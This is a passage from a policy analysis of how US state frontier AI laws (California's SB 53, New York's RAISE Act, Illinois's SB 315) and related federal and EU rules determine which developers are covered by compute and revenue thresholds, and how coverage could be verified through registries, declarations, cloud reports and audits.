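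The same comparison would help only a little with AI developers. If a developer told customers that it had registered with DIGIT, anyone could check the claim against DIGIT's list. If it published a full frontier AI framework under SB 53 but was missing from the list, a reader could reasonably ask why. But Privacy Shield membership was valuable to companies, so dishonest ones claimed to have it. A dishonest AI developer is more likely to want to stay off the list, and it can do that without making any claim to check.

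### How do the AI laws compare?

| Regime | Who decides whether it applies | Required filing | Who signs | What outsiders can see | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-broker register | The company | Yearly registration, if covered | An authorized employee or agent | The public register and brokers' advertising | $200 a day for failing to register |
| SB 253 and SB 261 (climate) | The company, though CARB published a draft list | Emissions and climate-risk reports, if covered | No signature rule in either act | Published reports and CARB's draft list | Up to $500,000 a year (SB 253) or $50,000 (SB 261) |
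| GRAS food ingredients | The company | None; notices are voluntary | A company official or agent, if there is a notice | Notices sent to FDA and some companies' announcements | None for silence; FDA can act against an unapproved additive |
| Part 500 (cybersecurity) | DFS, in effect, by licensing | Yearly certificate or acknowledgment of failings | The top executive and the security chief | DFS's published orders | Often millions of dollars in announced cases |
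| Transatlantic data transfers | The company, which joins voluntarily | Yearly certification | An authorized representative | The public list and the company's privacy policy | Usually an FTC order first, then fines for breaking it |
| SB 53 | The developer | No registration; framework, reports and risk summaries, if large | No signature rule in the act | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
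| RAISE Act | The developer | Registration every two years, plus documents like California's, if large | No signature rule in the act; the statement names contacts | DIGIT's list, framework and transparency reports | $1,000 a day for failing to register; up to $1 million, then $3 million, per violation, large developers only |

New York's arrangement most resembles the data-broker register, but its daily fine is five times as high. At New York's rate, S&P Global's fine would have been $313,000.

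California's arrangement for AI falls between the GRAS rule and the climate laws. A developer that decides it is exempt does not have to tell anyone, like a company that decides its food ingredient is GRAS, and the state has not published a list of developers it thinks are covered. SB 53 is stricter than the GRAS rule in one important way, because a large developer that accepts its status must publish its safety documents, while a company that relies on GRAS can keep its evidence private.

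The AI laws also rely on numerical thresholds, while the GRAS rule relies on expert opinion. Scientists can honestly disagree about whether experts generally recognize an ingredient as safe, but except in doubtful cases close to the threshold, honest engineers with the same training logs will usually agree on whether a model passed 10^26 operations. Self-determined coverage should therefore produce fewer honest errors for AI than for food, though it doesn't make dishonest ones any easier for outsiders to detect.

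### Which lessons fit a field of about ten companies?

Perhaps ten companies are large frontier developers. A regulator would also need to watch companies just under a threshold, but the total is probably a few dozen at most. The other regimes deal with hundreds or thousands of companies.

Someone has to look for the companies that don't come forward, whatever the size of the industry. The FDA waited for companies to come forward and still can't say within a factor of three how many ingredients it was never told about. CalPrivacy searched and found companies that had been missing for months.

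Public evidence helped regulators in other industries, and it would help with AI too. CalPrivacy could look at what brokers were selling, and the FTC could compare a privacy policy with a list. When the deciding fact was inside the company, as with First Unum's login settings, the regulator usually discovered it after something had gone wrong. An AI developer's operation count is also internal to the company.

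Regulators of large industries are also more likely than AI regulators to discover false certificates by chance. If 2% of companies each year suffered an incident serious enough to expose a false certificate, a regulator of 3,000 companies would have 60 opportunities a year to discover one, while a regulator of ten would average one every five years. DFS's record with false certificates is therefore a poor guide to how many errors DIGIT would find by chance.

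Random audits have the same limitation. A regulator that audits one company in 20 would examine 150 out of 3,000 each year, enough to estimate how common errors are and to worry the companies it doesn't audit. At that rate, a regulator of ten developers would do one audit every two years. It could instead audit all ten every year with less work than the 150 audits would take, if it had the legal power and the technical staff.

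The usual excuses for not checking are also weaker when there are few companies to check. FDA long argued that mandatory notices would take too many resources, which was plausible for an agency that might receive thousands of them. CARB's errors came largely from matching two huge databases by computer. A state official listing possible frontier developers could research them all by hand in a few weeks and avoid duplicate entries.

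Fines may be harder to win against AI developers. National Public Data didn't contest CalPrivacy's allegations, so the agency won by default. Most of the other companies settled, which makes sense when the fine is smaller than the likely legal bill. A leading AI developer can afford to fight over the meaning of "affiliate" for years, and it might do so to avoid a public finding that it broke a safety law. But one decided case would have more influence in this industry, because every other developer's lawyers would read it.

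The biggest difference is in the consequences of missing a company. If CalPrivacy overlooks one broker in 100, Californians can still send deletion requests to the other 99. But when a state overlooks one large frontier developer in ten, the public gets no framework from that company and no summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Good information about the other nine doesn't make up for that if the missing company's model is the dangerous one.

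## Who else could decide or check coverage?

### The case for letting developers decide

An official who had to rule on coverage would have to ask the developer for its training logs and accounts, which the developer already has. Unless the developer is close to a threshold, deciding coverage only requires comparing two numbers with two limits, and anyone who made the comparison would get the same answer.

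An early version of California's SB 1047 would have let a developer certify that its model wasn't extremely dangerous, but only before training started. ITIF objected in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that developers would have to predict how well a model would perform before it existed. SB 53's test is easier because a developer has to predict only how many operations it will use, which it must plan anyway to reserve enough chips.

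*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. Most of them are easy to classify, so an official who ruled on all of them would mostly confirm what was already clear. The paper also warns that regulators who suspect companies of gaming a computing threshold may start auditing how those companies train models, which would burden both sides heavily without making anyone safer.

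### The case against

The small number of companies also weakens the argument about cost, because a state could check ten developers for very little money. But the number may grow. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test will keep some of their developers out of the upper tier, but more companies will have to work out which requirements apply to them.

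A developer near a threshold also has a stake in its own decision about whether it is covered. If a laboratory with $600 million in revenue passes 10^26 operations only when repeated calculations count, leaving them out means it doesn't have to publish a framework, submit quarterly risk summaries or register in New York. It may sincerely think that they shouldn't count, but nobody with the opposite interest examines the choice.

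A company's decision that it is exempt also leaves no public record. If three companies each decided they were exempt, officials in neither state would know how many had done so, or that two of them had read "affiliate" in opposite ways. This makes the laws harder to enforce and to improve, because officials reviewing the thresholds can't see which companies have decided they fall just outside them.

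### Could better definitions make coverage easier to check?

California's Department of Technology must deliver its first yearly review of the definitions by 1 January 2027. There was no public sign of the report by late November 2026.

The California Legislature wanted simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, but these aims conflict. Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report For AI Governance* lists the types of threshold that the governor's working group considered in 2025, including company size, training compute, benchmark performance and number of users. The table compares these and the research-spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer.

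| Measure | Can the developer tell before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually, from its plans | Yes, except near the threshold | Only roughly |
| Last year's revenue | Yes | Yes, unless control of an affiliate is in doubt | Yes for listed companies, seldom for others |
| Benchmark performance | No | Only if everyone agrees on the benchmark | Yes, once they can use the model |
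| Number of users | No | Fairly | Partly, from traffic estimates |
| Research spending | Yes, from its budget | Only with a clear definition of AI research | Partly, from published accounts |

Benchmark performance is the easiest of these for outsiders to verify in a released model, but a developer that relied on it would have the problem ITIF described. Outsiders also couldn't benchmark a model the company uses only internally.

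The review costs little because an existing department does it. But the department can only advise, and a California law passed in 2027 to change the definitions would normally take effect in January 2028. The review also concerns the definitions, so even if the department recommended a perfect threshold, each developer would still apply it to itself. The act doesn't stop the department from suggesting a registration rule too, but it doesn't require one.

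### Could a regulator designate developers?

The European Union gives its regulator more power. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can itself change the threshold, whereas California, as Maldonado notes, requires only a yearly reassessment.

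Article 52 deals with coverage more directly. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. If the developer thinks its model should be exempt, it can argue for this, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model without being notified, and it must publish a list of the models it has classified this way. The developer still counts its own operations to determine whether it meets the threshold.

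A state could adopt part of this without changing its thresholds. For example, if an agency estimated that a laboratory's training run used 1.04 × 10^26 operations, it could write to the laboratory and treat it as covered unless the laboratory produced logs showing otherwise within 30 days. The burden of proof would then be on the laboratory, and the agency wouldn't have to sue to see its evidence.

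Maldonado would go further and have Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) agrees that numerical thresholds will need updating, since those based on training compute may become obsolete. But officials would need expertise to update them well, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even frequent, expert updates would keep training compute a good guide to risk.

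A designated company can also sue. In 2014 a council of federal financial regulators designated the insurer MetLife for stricter supervision. MetLife sued, and a federal judge canceled the designation in 2016. A large AI developer could afford a similar lawsuit. California would also have to reopen a question it settled in 2025 to adopt designation, because legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer from SB 53 before it passed.

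### A signed declaration of non-coverage

A state could instead require companies that consider themselves exempt to say so in writing. The declaration could be a single page, signed by a senior executive, that gives the operation count of the company's biggest model, the method of counting, and the group's revenue for the preceding year. New York's Department of Financial Services already takes similar notices from financial companies that claim an exemption from its cybersecurity rules.

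A company could decide for itself that it doesn't have to file, but a lower threshold would largely solve this problem. If every developer that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations had to file, a laboratory at 9 × 10^25 could argue in good faith about whether it had passed 10^26, but it couldn't plausibly claim to be below 10^25. Outsiders could see this too, because even if their estimate of 9 × 10^25 were too high by a factor of three, the true figure would be 3 × 10^25, still well above the filing threshold.

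The paperwork would be trivial for these companies, since a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the Nvidia H100 prices used earlier. Epoch AI knew of 12 developers with models that large in mid-2025, so one official could probably read every declaration.

Like New York's cybersecurity certificates, a declaration would give an investigator a signed statement to compare with the company's records, though it wouldn't prove that the numbers were right. Legislators would also have to add a penalty that applies to companies of any size, because the current penalties apply only to large developers.

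### Could cloud companies report their customers?

Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud company may have better evidence of a training run than any official has. SB 1047 would have used that evidence. CSIS notes that the bill placed duties on compute providers as well as developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act place them only on developers.

A cloud company could make a useful report to the state without understanding its customers' models. It already records chip-hours for billing, so it could report which customers had used more than a certain number. That number is hard to set. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours, but a laboratory could rent 24 million from each of three companies and stay below a limit of 70 million at each.

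A limit of 7 million chip-hours would catch all three rentals. It would also catch any business that ran 800 chips continuously for a year, perhaps to answer customers' questions with another company's model. The state would receive confidential information about many companies that had not trained any models, and cloud customers would reasonably object.

Cloud reports would also miss developers that own their chips, including some of the biggest developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered them by requiring reports from anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster half that size would take about 58 days, but it fell below the order's reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

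### Do Illinois's audits check coverage?

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act uses the same thresholds as the California and New York laws. According to the National Law Review, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, and it had support from AI safety advocates and parts of the industry.

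From 1 January 2027, the law requires developers to file yearly disclosure statements covering their corporate identity, ownership, contacts and fees, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their frameworks. The duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports, report incidents and undergo audits begin a year later. Its maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

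An auditor will check whether a developer follows its safety framework. The developer must publish a redacted summary of the audit report, while the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive the full version. Such audits would help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which outsiders had to judge from published documents whether OpenAI had followed its own rules.

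An audit requirement would be much less effective for a laboratory that wrongly considers itself exempt, because that laboratory wouldn't hire an auditor. But if a developer had registered because of one frontier model and wrongly treated a second as too small to count, an auditor with access to its training records might notice. Legislators could make this more likely by requiring the auditor to confirm the operation count of every model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

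### What will California's outside verifiers do?

California passed two laws on outside checks in September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but payment can't depend on the result.

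No developer has to hire an auditor, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Late amendments removed a proposed state AI commission and minimum safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those changes but still thought it premature for one state to create its own system. A company gets some benefit from an audit, since a court may consider it as evidence if someone sues over harm from the model.

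The second law, AB 1405, concerns the auditors' honesty. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date anyone selling an audit of compliance with state AI law must be registered. The public can report misconduct, and an auditor can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), although registration fees should cover some of that.

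These laws could produce people qualified to check coverage. This would be much simpler than testing a model for dangerous capabilities. An accountant could add up the group's revenue and an engineer could read the training logs, and neither would need to run the model. By contrast, The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

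That arrangement also shows why independence is difficult. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A coverage auditor would feel the same pressure, perhaps more strongly, because finding a client exempt would save the client money every year.

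Governor Newsom wants to require outside checks. On 18 September 2026 he ordered the agency to speed up both laws and asked for proposals within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that one idea he wanted considered was placing a verification organization inside each frontier company. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that he vetoed some of the same measures in SB 1047 two years earlier.

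The panel's recommendations came out on 18 November. They include licensing auditors, considering whether state officials should assign them to companies, and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. That figure would help an investigator, though it isn't the total computing used to train a model. CalMatters' list of the recommendations includes nothing on who should decide whether a developer is covered. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

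Auditors could solve much of the coverage problem if the state assigned them to companies just below the thresholds as well as those above. If it assigned them only to companies that had declared themselves covered, a misclassified developer would escape the new rules along with the old ones.

### Would a test based on spending work better?

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing, passes a certain amount, regardless of the individual models it develops.

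The main argument is that training compute is becoming a worse measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more computing power for this. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took fewer operations than the threshold of 10^26. The computing that a model uses to answer questions doesn't count towards that threshold.

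The count may also get harder. A future model might keep learning after its release, making it unclear when training ended. Or a company might use a frontier model to discover a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that states whose laws have identical wording could answer such questions differently, so a model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

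A spending test avoids these problems and covers some companies that the current tests miss. Suppose a laboratory spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, sells nothing, and has trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. It falls outside both state laws, but a $1 billion spending test would cover it.

Spending is also easier to audit than a training run, because accountants examine it every year. But outsiders would still have trouble checking the spending of private companies that don't publish accounts. Listed companies usually report research spending as one total, which in Alphabet's case includes work on much besides AI. A company near the limit could call some engineers' salaries "product support" instead of research, just as it can now choose a favorable way to count operations. Unless an agency ruled on such questions, each company would still decide for itself whether it was covered.

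The spending test could also miss a cheap but dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators have to use some proxy, and a company's budget is at least harder to shrink than the operation count of one model. A state could reduce the risk by covering any company that met either a spending threshold or a computing threshold, but it would then have two sets of borderline cases.

### Would federal law change who decides?

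No federal law had replaced the state acts by mid-November 2026. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The order also told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply with SB 53.

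Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast wrote in June 2026 that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts. The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Congress could override the states, but it has twice declined to. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach a ban to a defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

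Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. For three years, it would block state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as those laws. Licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, and CAISI would oversee the system with $300 million over three years.

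Published accounts of the draft don't describe an agency that would rule on coverage, so developers would presumably still decide for themselves. They would have more reason to be careful, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day.

The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped would happen in November, with a possible floor vote on a combined package in December. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because it would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke their licenses.

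Summaries of the FRONTIER Act differ on what determines a developer's duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size, which a company could work out from its own records, as it does now. Saxena describes duties that depend on what a system can do. If capability determined coverage, someone would have to test the model first, and the tester would have a large say in which developers the law covered.

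A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. The department would have to judge which systems qualified before giving an order. For the bill's ongoing duties, such as maintaining a way to shut a model down, developers would probably have to decide first whether it covered them. The bill would also require them to preserve forensic records. If those included training logs, a company would be less likely to have deleted the evidence of its operation count before an investigator looked for it.

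Even a federal law that left SB 53 in force could affect coverage in California. The Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with a federal one as far as SB 53's purposes allow. OES may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, but a developer must first declare to OES that it intends to use this option. By doing so, the developer would state in writing that it considers itself covered, which California doesn't otherwise require.
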